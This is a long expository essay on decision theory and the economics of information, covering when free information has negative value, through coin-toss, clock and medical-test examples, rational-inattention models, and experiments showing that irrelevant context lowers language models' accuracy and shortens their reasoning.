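Neth replies that expected utility theory can also require an agent to refuse free information, so critics can't count such refusals only against its rivals. For this to happen, the agent only has to doubt that she will update correctly, even if she in fact always does.

Someone will toss a fair coin twice. Ann can bet on the second toss, winning 1 dollar if she is right and losing 2 if she is wrong, or she can decline. Either bet is worth −50 cents, so she declines. Someone then offers to tell her the result of the first toss before she decides. The tosses are independent, so the result can't help her. But Ann thinks there is a probability ε that she would commit the gambler's fallacy and, for example, on hearing "heads" become 90% confident of tails and bet on it. Hearing the result is therefore worth −ε/2 dollars to her, and she should refuse.

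In Neth's second case the information is relevant. The coin now has an unknown bias, and after seeing one toss Ann should think there is a two-thirds chance that the next will match it. She can make a small bet, winning or losing 1 dollar, or a rash one that wins 2 and loses 10. If she updates correctly, she will make the small bet on a match, which is worth ⅔ − ⅓ = 33 cents. If she overreacts, she will make the rash bet, which is worth ⅔ × 2 − ⅓ × 10 = −2 dollars. With a probability ε of overreacting, the gross value of seeing the toss is

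⅓(1 − ε) − 2ε.

This is positive if ε is below one in seven, so Ann should look if ε is 10% but not if it is 20%. (Neth has the overreacting Ann become exactly 90% confident, which makes the two bets equally attractive. She must be slightly more confident to prefer the rash one.) If Ann could commit in advance to the small bet on whichever side came up, looking would be worth 33 cents however likely she was to overreact.

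Neth argues that such doubt is reasonable. Whether someone will update correctly is a question of fact, and people have evidence about it from psychology and from their own past mistakes. A stroke could also impair their reasoning, and Neth notes that AI agents can malfunction. An agent who was completely certain of her future reasoning would have to stay certain even after learning that she had taken a drug that causes the gambler's fallacy. Ann may never have made such a mistake and may fully intend not to, but she is rational to refuse because she has reason to expect that she might.

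Neth also proves that for an agent with such a doubt, however slight, there is some decision for which she should refuse free information. The proof assumes that her errors are unrelated to which act is best. It doesn't follow that she should often refuse. With a doubt of one in a thousand, Ann should still look in the second case. She should refuse only if the penalties for overreacting were much larger.

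This plausibly explains some everyday refusals of information. A patient may decline a blood test because a marker that had risen within the normal range would worry her into having unnecessary tests. An investor may avoid checking a portfolio every day for fear of trading on random movements. Someone may refuse to listen to a manipulative person who says only true things. Neth accepts that such cases may have other explanations, such as a dislike of bad news, and doesn't claim to have ruled them out.

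However, the comparison with rival theories only partly succeeds. Ann refuses the information only because she expects to make a mistake. Gamma-maximin can require an agent to pay for ignorance even when she is certain that she will update correctly and apply the rule without error. A critic can therefore blame the rule for that agent's choice, but can blame Ann's refusal only on a possible lapse.

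### Evidence that the agent cannot identify exactly

An agent may reason perfectly and still be unsure what she has learned. In Ahmed and Salow's example, an unmarked clock has a hand with 60 possible positions, and an onlooker can judge its position only to within one. Suppose she can buy two bets for 60 cents each. ODD pays a dollar if the hand is on an odd number, and EVEN if it is on an even number. Before she looks, each bet is worth 50 cents to her, so she buys neither.

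If the hand is at 53, she learns from a glance that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these numbers are even, so EVEN now seems worth 67 cents. She buys it and loses her 60 cents. If the hand is at 52, both neighbours are odd, so she buys ODD and loses again. The same happens at every position, so a free look at the clock has a gross value of −60 cents, even though everything she learns from it is true.

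The obvious objection is that people can always tell what their evidence is. If the onlooker could tell that she had learned exactly "51, 52 or 53", she could work out that the hand was at 52, since no other position would teach her that. She would then buy EVEN and gain 40 cents. Ahmed and Salow reply that a glance at an unmarked clock surely can't reveal the exact position, even to someone who knows how the example works. The objection's view of evidence and their description of the clock are both natural, but they can't both be right, and Ahmed and Salow leave the dispute open.

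Another objection is that the onlooker can't act on a belief without knowing that she has it. Ahmed and Salow answer with an example from the ancient philosopher Chrysippus. A dog comes to a fork with three paths, smells that its quarry took neither of the first two, and runs down the third. The dog acts rationally on its belief without having any beliefs about its beliefs.

A more practical doubt is whether the onlooker would spread her confidence widely enough for the trap to work. If she gives the true position 80% and each neighbour 10%, she would buy the winning bet, and looking would be worth 40 cents. But if she gives the true position 40% and each neighbour 30%, she would still pay 55 cents for the losing bet. The trap can work at some price only if each neighbour gets more than 25%. Ahmed and Salow suggest imagining someone who has guessed the position many times, has been right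 one time in three and has never been out by more than one position. That record would justify equal confidence in all three positions.

Das (2023), in *The Value of Biased Information*, notes that one can reject the clock example by denying that the onlooker knows beforehand how precise her glance will be, and offers another example that doesn't depend on this. An agent is about to enter a room and is 99% confident that one of its walls is red and made of sandalwood. She thinks there is a 0.5% chance that the wall is made of sandalwood but is white and lit by red light, and a 0.5% chance that it is red but made of ordinary wood perfumed with sandalwood. She has ruled out the two tricks occurring together. In all three cases, the wall will look red and smell of sandalwood.

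Das assumes that perception can give people evidence about the world itself, and not just about how things look or smell, but only when what they perceive is true. If the wall is red sandalwood, the agent learns this and her confidence in it rises to 100%. If it is white sandalwood, she can learn by smell that it is sandalwood, but she can't learn by sight that it is red. She can then rule out only the perfumed wall, so her confidence that the wall is red sandalwood rises to 0.99/0.995, or about 99.5%. It rises to the same level if the wall is red but perfumed. She knows before she enters that her confidence will rise in every case, including the two in which she is wrong. This can't happen when an agent's possible lessons form a partition, because her confidence afterwards must average out to what it was before.

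Suppose she must choose between a bet that pays 1,000 dollars if the wall is red sandalwood and a certain 992.50 dollars. Before entering the room, she values the bet at 990 dollars, so she takes the certain sum. After entering, she is sure to value the bet at about 995 dollars or more, so she will take the bet. By her current estimate, entering first would cost her 2.50 dollars, so she should choose before going in.

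The argument depends on what counts as evidence. If the agent learns only that the wall looks red and smells of sandalwood, her confidence stays at 99%, because she expected this in every case. She then takes the certain sum whether or not she has been inside, so the gross value of entering is zero. Anyone who thinks that people can always tell what their evidence is can avoid the argument's conclusion this way, but they must then give up the natural idea that a person who sees a red wall in good light learns that it is red. If Das's account of perception is right, the agent has no fault to correct, and it is rational for her to stay outside until she has chosen.

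### When knowing is itself the harm

Consider again the reader who is offered a free summary that reveals the villain of a crime novel. Suppose she values the novel at 10 if she doesn't know the ending and at 3 if she does, and she values the biography at 6. Without the summary, she reads the novel and gets 10. With it, she switches to the biography and gets 6. Switching is the right choice once she knows the ending, because 6 is more than 3, but the gross value of the summary is 6 − 10 = −4.

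Bradley and Steele discuss a similar case of someone choosing between reading *Murder on the Orient Express* and taking a walk. They don't count it as an exception to Good's theorem, because reading a detective story is a different act when one already knows the murderer. They argue that evidence that changes the outcomes is not free in Good's sense. On the definition used here, the summary is still free, and the reader is right to refuse it. The theorem survives either way, but to tell whether the summary is free on Bradley and Steele's definition, one must know how the reader feels about knowing the ending, not just the price and the reading time.

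A more serious example is the genetic test for Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder that gradually damages the brain. The child of an affected parent has an even chance of carrying the gene, yet many people at risk decline the test, perhaps because they dread the result. Whether that dread gives the test a negative value depends on how distress grows with the probability of having the gene, since a good result would bring relief.

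Suppose a woman has a one-half chance of having the gene, and living with a probability p of having it lowers her wellbeing by 20p. Without the test, she loses 10. With it, she loses either nothing or 20, which also averages 10. Her distress therefore doesn't affect the value of the test, and if the result would improve her plans by 3, she should take it. Now suppose her distress is 20p² instead, so that uncertainty is much easier to live with than a bad result. She loses only 5 without the test, but still loses 10 on average with it. The test lowers her wellbeing by 5 on average and improves her plans by 3, so its gross value is −2.

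Her refusal is rational if she has judged her feelings correctly. If she overestimates how long the distress would last, she may be turning down a test that would help her. A treatment that worked only if she started it early could also make the test worth taking. If it raised the value of knowing from 3 to 8, the gross value of the test would be 3, and she should take it despite the distress.

Commitment doesn't help her as it helps the person facing an indulgence, or Ann with her coin. Even if she fixed every later decision in advance, she would still have to live with knowing the result. It might help if someone else learned it instead. If she wants a child who doesn't carry the gene, a fertility clinic could test her embryos and implant only those without it, without telling her what it found. Her child's health would then depend on a fact she never learned. Ahmed and Salow recommend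 this kind of arrangement in their replacement for Good's rule. The clinic would have to treat every couple the same way, or she could work out the result from how it treated her.

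## Can scarce attention make free information harmful?

An offer of extra information can't hurt an agent who can ignore it without losing anything, even if she has little attention to spare and any she gives it must be taken from something else.

Let M be the set of ways she can already use her attention, such as skimming a report, reading it closely or leaving it shut. Each way m has a gross value G(m) and a cost c(m). The offer adds new ways and leaves the old ones as they were, so the new set N contains everything in M. Her best net payoff is

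before the offer: the maximum of G(m) − c(m) over all m in M;

after the offer: the maximum of G(m) − c(m) over all m in N, which is at least as large.

The proof holds however high the costs are, as long as there is free disposal, meaning that the old options remain available at their old costs. Models of inattention usually assume this. In *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2019), a doctor's costs depend on how much of a drug company's research she reads, not on how much the company publishes. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) likewise assumes that players can save costs by acquiring only the information they use. In practice, ignoring information often takes effort.

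### When ignoring takes effort

A phone call can make someone lose her place in a long calculation before she knows who is calling, and hanging up at once doesn't restore it. She can still finish the calculation, but it will take more effort than it would have without the call.

Other material is costly to ignore when the agent has to read some of it to find out that it is irrelevant. In the worked example, the 80% report on the gamble has a gross value of 20. If it costs 10 to read, its net value is 10. Suppose it arrives in a pile with 15 other documents that look the same from outside, each of which costs 1 to open and dismiss. On average, she opens 7.5 of them before she finds the report, so its net value falls to 2.5. With 25 other documents, the search would cost 12.5 on average, which is more than the report's net value of 10, so she leaves the whole pile unread and gets 0.

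A sender can exploit this. *Attention Manipulation* (2017) argues that a firm forced to disclose its product's hidden flaws may disclose them "along with an avalanche of irrelevant information", which may leave consumers no better off than before the rule. In the paper's model, firms required to explain their products in simple terms respond by making the products themselves more complicated.

In all these cases, the harm comes from the time or effort required. The report in the pile still has a gross value of 20, and the agent would read it if someone marked its envelope.

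### An appendix that lowers accuracy

The loss can also take a form that no bill or timesheet would show. Suppose the agent can read the 80% report at no cost, but the sender adds an appendix she didn't request. It has nothing to do with the gamble. She can't skip it, however, and with more to take in she misreads the main report more often. The verdict as she understands it is now right only 70% of the time, whether or not the risk pays. Acting on it is worth

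100 × (0.4 × 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.3) = 10,

compared with 20 before. Nobody has charged her anything, and she may not have spent an extra minute, but the appendix has cost her 10. If a longer one lowered her accuracy to 60%, the report would be worthless.

The two-line proof doesn't apply, because she can no longer choose to read the report alone with 80% accuracy. She would pay up to 10 for a copy without the appendix, much as Hirshleifer's traders would pay an outsider to keep quiet. Unlike the traders' news, though, the appendix contains nothing that is harmful for her to know.

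### Better off with worse decisions

Even with free disposal, the proof shows only that an agent's net payoff won't fall. Her decisions can still get worse. Suppose the 80% report costs 15 to read, for a net value of 5, and someone offers her a free one-line summary of it that is right 70% of the time. She takes the summary and no longer finds the full report worth reading. Her net payoff rises from 5 to 10, while the expected payoff of her decision falls from 20 to 10. She is right to accept the summary, but a client who receives the decision's payoff and doesn't bear her reading cost would want her to refuse it.

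In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study this effect when the free information is advice from an AI system. In their main example, a clinician must decide whether to treat a patient. Treatment is worth 3 if the patient's condition is severe (probability 0.1), 1 if it is mild (0.3), and −3 if it is one that treatment makes worse (0.6). Before deciding, the clinician can investigate at a cost measured by mutual information. The AI's advice reveals, without error, only whether the condition is severe.

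| | Payoff of the decision | Cost of investigating | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 0.364 | 0.244 | 0.120 |
| With free advice | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |

Without advice, the clinician investigates because she might find a severe case, and she also finds some mild ones. Once the AI has flagged the severe cases, only the mild ones are left to find. In the rational-inattention model, investigating is worthwhile only if the average of exp(payoff) for treatment exceeds 1. Among unflagged patients, this average is ⅓ × e + ⅔ × e⁻³, or about 0.94, so she stops investigating and treats none of them. Decisions are 17.6% worse on average, and the patients harmed are those with mild cases, who all go untreated.

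Chen and colleagues prove that free information can't be harmful when there are only two possible states, whatever the payoffs. Advice can then change how much someone investigates, but there is only one distinction to investigate. With three or more states, advice can draw her attention away from a distinction that matters. In another of their examples, a triage clerk sorts cases into three urgent classes, each worth 30 if correctly identified, and one routine class worth 5. Advice that a case is probably routine leads the clerk to put some attention into confirming this and less into telling the urgent classes apart, which causes a loss of under 1%.

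Better advice doesn't always solve the problem. Whenever some advice harms decisions, Chen and colleagues can construct a series of increasingly informative signals that first make decisions worse and then improve them. Making advice easier to interpret can also make decisions worse, because people then rely on it more and check less.

Free advice never lowers the clinician's own net payoff when the cost of investigating is based on mutual information, but it can under a quadratic cost. Advice can lower her payoff only if it raises the average cost of the investigation she would have run without it. Otherwise, she could run that same investigation and be no worse off. Under a quadratic cost, the average can rise because a test costs more when it moves beliefs further. If a condition has a 10% probability, a test that is right 80% of the time costs 0.030. If free advice first moves the probability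 to either 0 or 20%, the same test costs 0.042 on average. Free disposal fails because she can't forget the advice before she runs the test.

### Why a well-meaning sender may hold facts back

If a receiver's inattention can harm someone else, a sender who cares about the decision has a reason to control what the receiver sees. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) models a sender who wants the receiver to decide well but ignores the receiver's effort. It proves that revealing everything is guaranteed to be best only if there is a single issue to learn about. With several issues, the sender may hold back information about one so that the receiver pays more attention to another.

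A follow-up, *Optimal Attention Management* (2020, revised 2022), gives the example of a teacher preparing a student for an exam. The right answer to each question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student may answer with any number from −1 to 1 and scores 4 minus the square of his error. Attention lowers his utility by κ (kappa) times the squared distance between his beliefs before and after learning. The teacher cares only about the score.

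Suppose there are 24 questions, eight of each kind, and κ is 0.68. If the teacher reveals every answer, the student's best plan is to learn only which way each question leans. He lumps half the uncertain questions with the true ones and half with the false ones, and answers ⅔ or −⅔. If the teacher instead presents one true and one false question as uncertain, the student finds it worthwhile to learn everything she tells him, and answers 1, −1 or 0.

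| | Average score | Attention cost | Net for the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| He learns nothing | 3.33 | 0 | 3.33 |
| She reveals everything, and he learns which way each question leans | 3.78 | 0.15 | 3.63 |
| She reveals everything, and he learns it all | 4.00 | 0.45 | 3.55 |
| She presents two questions as uncertain, and he learns all she tells him | 3.92 | 0.36 | 3.56 |

The student separates two groups of questions if the squared gap between his answers to them is at least κ times the squared distance between his beliefs about them. Here κ is 0.68, and the gap between his answers to the "true" and "uncertain" groups is 1 in both cases below. When the teacher reveals everything, the threshold is 0.68 × 2 = 1.36, so he blurs the two groups. When she mixes two other questions into the uncertain group, the groups become more alike and telling them apart takes less attention. The threshold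 falls to 0.68 × 1.46 = 0.99, so he separates them.

The student would rather have all the answers, because that leaves him with 3.63 instead of 3.56. The extra information therefore doesn't harm him, as the two-line proof implies. It is worse only by the teacher's standard, which counts his score and not his effort. Calling such a policy good for the receiver therefore assumes that he gives his own effort too much weight.

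Which kind of withholding works depends on how much effort attention takes. When it takes more, the teacher does better to exaggerate by presenting some uncertain questions as true or false. UCLA Economics' *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* describes a related model in which a well-meaning online retailer gives a definite recommendation when the right choice is clear-cut and full details otherwise. The customer then looks more closely at the cases of medium importance. Lipnowski and colleagues also cite a 2012 model of courts in which a judge reduces sentencing errors by excluding some evidence from a jury with limited attention.

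### More data for a fixed rule

So far the agent has always chosen the best act given what she has taken in. Many decisions instead follow a rule that nobody may change once the data arrive, such as a regulator's statistical test or a legal duty to act on an inspection. For rules that choose an act from the probabilities the data support, *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) shows that more informative data never raise an affected person's expected loss if and only if that loss is a concave function of those probabilities. Equivalently, the expected payoff must be a convex function of them, as it is for an agent who always picks the best act.

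A rule can fail this condition in the same gamble. Suppose the probability that the gamble pays is 0.8, and a rule permits the risk only at 0.8 or above. Without more data, the rule permits the risk, which is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. A free report will raise the probability to 1 one time in three and lower it to 0.7 otherwise. With the report, the rule permits the risk only a third of the time, for an average of 33. At 0.7, the risk would still be worth 40, but the rule forbids it. The report therefore has a gross value of −27, even though it is free to read and nobody misreads it. An agent free to choose would take the risk either way and still get an average of 60.

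Even under this rule, a perfect report would raise the average payoff to 80, because the rule makes no mistakes when the probability is 0 or 1. The harm comes from data that move beliefs into a range where the rule chooses badly. Iqbal and Rainforth point out that an experimenter can then rationally prefer less informative data, because the experimenter's beliefs and aims haven't changed and only the person acting is different.

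In their simulations, a manufacturer inspects a batch of goods, destroying each unit it tests, and a sceptical consumer accepts the batch only if at least 80% sure that it is good. The consumer also suspects four of the batch's 16 zones. An inspection policy designed for the manufacturer's own beliefs usually stops early, and the consumer then accepts fewer than 1% of batches. The policy's average loss is 0.65, worse than the 0.52 from inspecting at random. A policy that takes the consumer's acceptance rule into account makes 96% of its first five inspections in the suspected zones and cuts the average loss to 0.27.

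A trained language model, like the one behind a chatbot, resembles a fixed rule in that the settings that determine how it turns text into an answer don't change after training. Iqbal and Rainforth's theorem doesn't cover such models directly, because their answers need not depend on correctly calculated probabilities. But given the theorem, we can't presume that more text must help them.

### Language models and added context

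Engineers measure a model's input, or *context*, in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether lengthening the context makes models worse at a problem that stays the same. They inserted filler between the facts and the question in mathematics, general knowledge and programming problems, and checked whether the model could still recite each problem word for word.

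Du and colleagues found that adding 30,000 tokens of essays as filler cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at solving general-knowledge problems by 24.2%, even though it could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems exactly. When they replaced the essays with blank spaces, accuracy still fell on every task for both Llama and the similar-sized Mistral-7B, by 7% to 48%. Moving the facts next to the question didn't prevent the decline. Larger commercial models were mostly less affected by blank space. GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and 1 on general knowledge, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 on mathematics.

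Du and colleagues also hid the filler from the model's attention, leaving only a gap in the token numbering. Accuracy still fell by at least 8 points on every task, which they took as evidence that length alone does harm. Liu (2026) disputes this reading in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. In Liu's test, a model has to find a four-digit code in a long text. With 32,000 tokens of visible, neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code at least 96% of the time. When Liu hid the same filler, accuracy dropped to about 50%. Hiding text therefore lowers accuracy in itself, probably because training never includes such gaps.

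Blank space may be unusual in the same way. On general-knowledge questions, Liu's model scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. So some of the loss that Du and colleagues found may come from the strangeness of thousands of spaces in a row. This doesn't explain the larger losses they found with ordinary essays, and Liu accepts that length may still harm reasoning.

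What did hurt Liu's models was text that resembled the answer. A model spreads its attention over the tokens so that the weights add up to one. If the evidence has score s* and each other token j has score sⱼ, the evidence receives

exp(s*) / [exp(s*) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)].

Adding a thousand tokens, each with a ten-thousandth of the evidence's weight, reduces the evidence's share of the total weight only to 91%. Adding one statement with the same weight as the evidence cuts it to 50%. Across 126,473 trials with five small models, the evidence's share explained 35–58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while length explained at most 8%. Accuracy was at least 97% when no other statement gave a code for the same word, and between 25% and 52% when at least one did. But nothing in the task as Liu describes it marks which code is correct, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. The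 rival statements make the evidence less informative, as noise does, so the result doesn't show that the models read badly.

Irrelevant text can do harm without contradicting anything. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) traces how an unrelated passage attracts attention in a model's later layers and makes the correct answer less likely. The effect depends on the passage's content rather than its position, and stops growing at about 50 tokens.

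Extra context can also change the length of a model's reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, either alone or after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Change in length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | −43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | −32% |
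| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | −51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | −14% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | −21% |

The models identified the extract as irrelevant and seemed to understand the problem. The main change was that they did less checking. On easier problems that Rodionov and colleagues analysed in detail, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer only 12% sooner, but its reasoning after that was 36% shorter. To test whether the context itself was responsible, the researchers removed the last 64 tokens from finished reasoning and had the model continue under different conditions. It stopped within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time without the extra text and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of it.

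This resembles the clinician who stops investigating, but she stops because the advice has made investigation less useful to her. Adding Shakespeare to a prompt doesn't make it less useful to check a mathematical answer. Long contexts do make each new token slower and more expensive to produce, which could justify thinking less, but even a few hundred extra tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%. Thinking less doesn't always reduce accuracy much. The largest cut, 74%, came when Gemini 3 Flash had first answered an unrelated science question, and its accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

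### How newer models fare

On average, meaningless filler does little harm to newer models' accuracy. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of invented words in front of questions from four tests. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any test, but it fell by 4 to 12 points on the worst-affected tenth of each test's questions and rose on others. Mistral Large 3 lost as much as 53 points on its worst tenth, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points overall on a science test. The filler hurt different models on different questions, so a user can't tell in advance which answers it will change.

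Finding things in long texts is close to a solved problem for the best models. According to Simon Willison, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100% on OpenAI's test of finding eight planted items in texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% in texts of up to a million. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as staying focused across millions of tokens.

Du and colleagues, however, argued that a model can find everything and still reason worse. *LEAPS* (2026) supports this with a wider range of tasks. As contexts grow from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, recall stays fairly steady, but performance drops by as much as 80% on some tasks, mostly those that involve tracking changes or learning patterns. *General Decision Models* (2026) finds that the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 falls even between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. Models can also struggle for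 reasons other than length. In *CL-bench Life* (2026), which uses messy material such as group chats and personal notes, the best of ten models solved only 19.3% of tasks, and success depended little on length.

Models can also learn to ignore irrelevant text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that irrelevant documents lowered a model's scores on factual questions by 30–40%. After training on questions with irrelevant context, the drop was only 10%. Free disposal of information therefore depends partly on the reader's skill.

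### Processing cost or negative value?

The appendix that lowers a reader's accuracy from 80% to 70% could be classed as either costly or harmful information. It isn't free information as defined at the outset, because it reduces accuracy elsewhere. The loss of 10 is then a processing cost that takes the form of mistakes rather than time.

There is a good case for the other answer, that the appendix has genuinely negative value. It would harm the reader even if it were free and took no time to read, and she would pay to avoid it, as people do with other information of genuinely negative value. Her limits are as much a fact of her situation as a rival's suspicion would be. Ann, who might commit the gambler's fallacy after hearing the result of a coin toss, also has a weakness in her own processing, and her loss counted as genuinely negative value. Counting every such mistake as a processing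 cost would again make free information harmless by definition.

The answer to this last objection lies in the word "elsewhere". Ann misuses what she has learned, and would do so even if someone told her in two words. The reader of the appendix makes no mistake about the appendix but misreads the report, because the appendix takes up capacity she needed for the report. That is a factual claim about where the harm comes from, and it could be false.

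Removing the appendix would restore the report's value to 20, but it wouldn't show whether the harm came from the effort of processing the appendix or from its content. Removing a plot summary also keeps a crime novel from being spoiled, and there the content does the harm. A more useful test is to have someone else read the appendix and give the reader all of its content in a line or two. If her accuracy returned to 80%, the harm came from the effort of processing. If she still chose worse, the content itself was harming her. The opposite test is to replace the appendix with equally long pages that contain no information. If these do the same harm, the content can't be the cause.

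Experiments on language models have come close to both tests. Blank spaces and invented words contain no information, so any harm they do must come from processing them. Du and colleagues also had Mistral-7B copy out the relevant facts, then solve the problem from the copy alone. With about 26,000 tokens of essays, its accuracy on school mathematics was 66.7% with the copying step and 35.5% without it. A short passage that pulls the model towards a wrong answer is closer to Ann's coin toss. If the harm stops growing at about 50 tokens and depends on their content, a shorter passage might do just as much harm. Context can therefore harm language models in both ways, but only the first is a reason to shorten inputs.

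Filtering can also discard useful information. *You don't need long context* (2026) finds that leading models lose little or no accuracy when they regularly condense their context into a short summary. But in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), limiting the context made agents deteriorate faster over long sequences of steps, presumably because it removed things they still needed. An agent that makes redundant tool calls fills its context sooner, so it must decide more often whether to cut it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a way to avoid some of these losses. The model keeps notes when its context fills up and can search the earlier material if the notes omit something. The old text then takes up no attention until the model searches for it, which is close to what free disposal requires.

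## How can one tell from behaviour which reason is at work?

To find out why an agent refuses information, an observer has to change the offer and see whether the agent still refuses.

The table shows how someone who now refuses information should respond to five changes, depending on her reason.

| Change | Learning costs too much | Others would react | She would choose badly afterwards | Knowing is unpleasant |
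|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make learning free and effortless | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Charge her for avoiding an effortless message | Hears the message | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Raise the stakes | Accepts once they are high enough | Depends on the others | Depends on her later choice | Depends on whether dread grows too |
| Keep her learning secret | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
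| Fix her act in advance | Refuses | Stops minding, if the others know | Stops minding | Refuses |

Real tests are less tidy. A change meant to affect one reason often affects another, and a person can have several reasons at once.

### Making the information free

*Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017), a review of the research, sets two conditions for calling a refusal *active avoidance*. The person must know that the information is available. She must also have free access to it, or be someone who would avoid it even if access were free. Rational inattention fails the second condition, because attending to one thing takes attention from another.

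The second condition is hard to check, because getting most information takes some time, effort or money. Golman and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV. Of those who had taken a test, 18% never went back for the result, and 23% of this group said they were afraid of it. Admitted fear therefore explains the behaviour of about 4% of those tested. The others who did not return may have found the trip inconvenient or not wanted to admit their fear. Golman and colleagues add that people can use this kind of inconvenience as an excuse, even to themselves. If a clinic phoned with the result, the trip would no longer be an excuse, and some frightened people might then listen.

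A more common problem is that "free" information still takes effort. *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (Exley and Kessler, 2023) shows how much this can matter, using six studies with 6,421 subjects, most of them online workers. The subjects played a game that Dana, Weber and Kuang introduced in 2007. The subject chooses between option A, which pays her 60 cents, and option B, which pays her 50 cents. One option, equally likely to be A or B, also pays a stranger 50 cents, while the other pays the stranger 10 cents. Before choosing, she can click a button to find out which is which, at no charge. Between 62% and 73% of subjects chose without clicking.

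A popular explanation is that people avoid information to protect their image. A subject who doesn't know that A hurts the stranger can take the extra 10 cents and still think of herself as kind. The information would have negative value for her, because it could force her to give up either the money or her good opinion of herself. To test this, Exley and Kessler ran a control in which both payments went to strangers, so the subject had nothing to gain by being selfish. Between 41% and 56% of subjects still avoided the information. By this comparison, image concerns explain 14% to 34% of the avoidance, depending on the study.

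Another method would have put the role of image at 40% to 56%. It takes the share of people who don't look and subtracts the share who choose selfishly when they know the payoffs (about a third). This treats everyone else who didn't look as protecting their image, including people who were confused or not paying attention.

One of the studies removed the possible reasons for avoidance one at a time:

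| Version of the game | Share who didn't look |
|---|---|
| The subject's money against a stranger's | 65% |
| Both payments go to strangers | 52% |
| The two strangers' interests also never conflict | 45% |
| The subject must also first say whether she wants to look | 20% |

In the third version, subjects can't be avoiding a choice between two people or bad news about which payoffs are possible. The drop from 52% to 45% is not statistically significant in this study alone, but it is when Exley and Kessler add data from another study. The last version changes only the layout. Instead of three buttons (A, B and "reveal"), the subject sees a separate question about whether to reveal the payoffs. Revealing them is free in both layouts, but the separate question more than halves avoidance.

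Exley and Kessler suggest three causes for this drop. A separate question is easier for confused subjects to understand. It gives those who click at random a one-in-two chance of looking instead of one in three. Lazy subjects can also no longer skip a screen by going straight to A or B. Of these, only laziness is a cost in the sense used here. When subjects were told that A was better for both people, 97% chose it, so they did care about the payoffs to some extent.

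A further control gave both payments to the subject, so her choice didn't affect a stranger. Without information, her best choice was A, which paid 90 cents on average. If she looked, she could get $1 or $1.10, an average of $1.05. Looking was worth 15 cents before counting the effort, yet 55% of subjects didn't look. Either they were willing to give up more than 15 cents to avoid a click and a little reading, or they made a mistake.

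An experimenter who can't remove the effort can hold it constant and change the content. Golman and colleagues describe a 1967 study by Brock and Balloun in which people listened to speeches through static that they could clear by pressing a button. Smokers pressed more during a speech that denied the link between smoking and cancer than during one that supported it, and non-smokers did the opposite. A press took the same effort during either speech, so effort alone can't explain the pattern. However, smokers may also have expected to learn more from the less familiar argument.

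### Paying people to learn or to stay ignorant

Suppose information has a gross value V to an agent and costs her c to acquire and process. She will accept it if someone pays her at least c − V. In the original gamble, this minimum payment is 25 − 20 = 5 for the costly 80% report and 0 − (−5) = 5 for the free 55% report that she must follow. Because the two payments are equal, an observer can't tell her reason from the payment she demands without also measuring V or c.

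La Nauze and Myers (2023), in *Do Consumers Acquire Information Optimally?*, tried to measure all three quantities. They asked 1,902 American adults to choose between a pack of LED light bulbs and a pack of halogen bulbs at various relative prices. Each person then said how much she would pay, or would need to be paid, to see what the bulbs cost to run. (Over ten years, the LEDs would save about 60 dollars.) A randomly drawn price determined who saw the information, and everyone then chose bulbs again. The changes in people's choices showed how much the information was worth to them. To measure effort, La Nauze and Myers asked how much people would want to be paid to read similar facts about obsolete bulbs, which couldn't help them choose.

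If people judge information well, those willing to pay a dollar more for it should gain a dollar more from it on average. In La Nauze and Myers's study, they gained only 4 cents more. People who saw the information were willing to pay an average of $23.92 for it, but its value to them averaged $8.36. Those willing to pay little tended to undervalue it, and those willing to pay a lot tended to overvalue it. Allowing for effort made no real difference, so La Nauze and Myers conclude that people misjudge what information is worth to them.

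Offers above 10 dollars were hypothetical, although the result holds without them. Careless answers would weaken the relationship, but they could reduce it from a dollar to 4 cents on their own only if they accounted for about 96% of the variation in what people said they would pay. Some people may also have paid out of curiosity, or to confirm what they already thought. People who initially preferred halogens and people in strongly Republican counties were more likely to undervalue the information. La Nauze and Myers see this as a hint of motivated reasoning, because the Trump administration had recently made light bulbs a political issue.

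More than 300 people wouldn't read the information even for 10 dollars, but only one participant in ten received a prize, so the offer was worth 1 dollar on average. Those who did read the page spent about two minutes on it and had to answer a question. Someone could refuse that offer because she had better things to do, so the refusals aren't strong evidence that the information had negative value.

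An offer to pay for ignorance is more revealing, provided that the message is short, because the second it takes to hear a sentence is not a good reason to pay to avoid it. In a 2011 experiment by Eil and Rao, described by Golman and colleagues, people took an IQ test or had others rate their looks, and then received partial feedback. Those whose early feedback was bad were less likely to want the full result, and some paid not to receive it.

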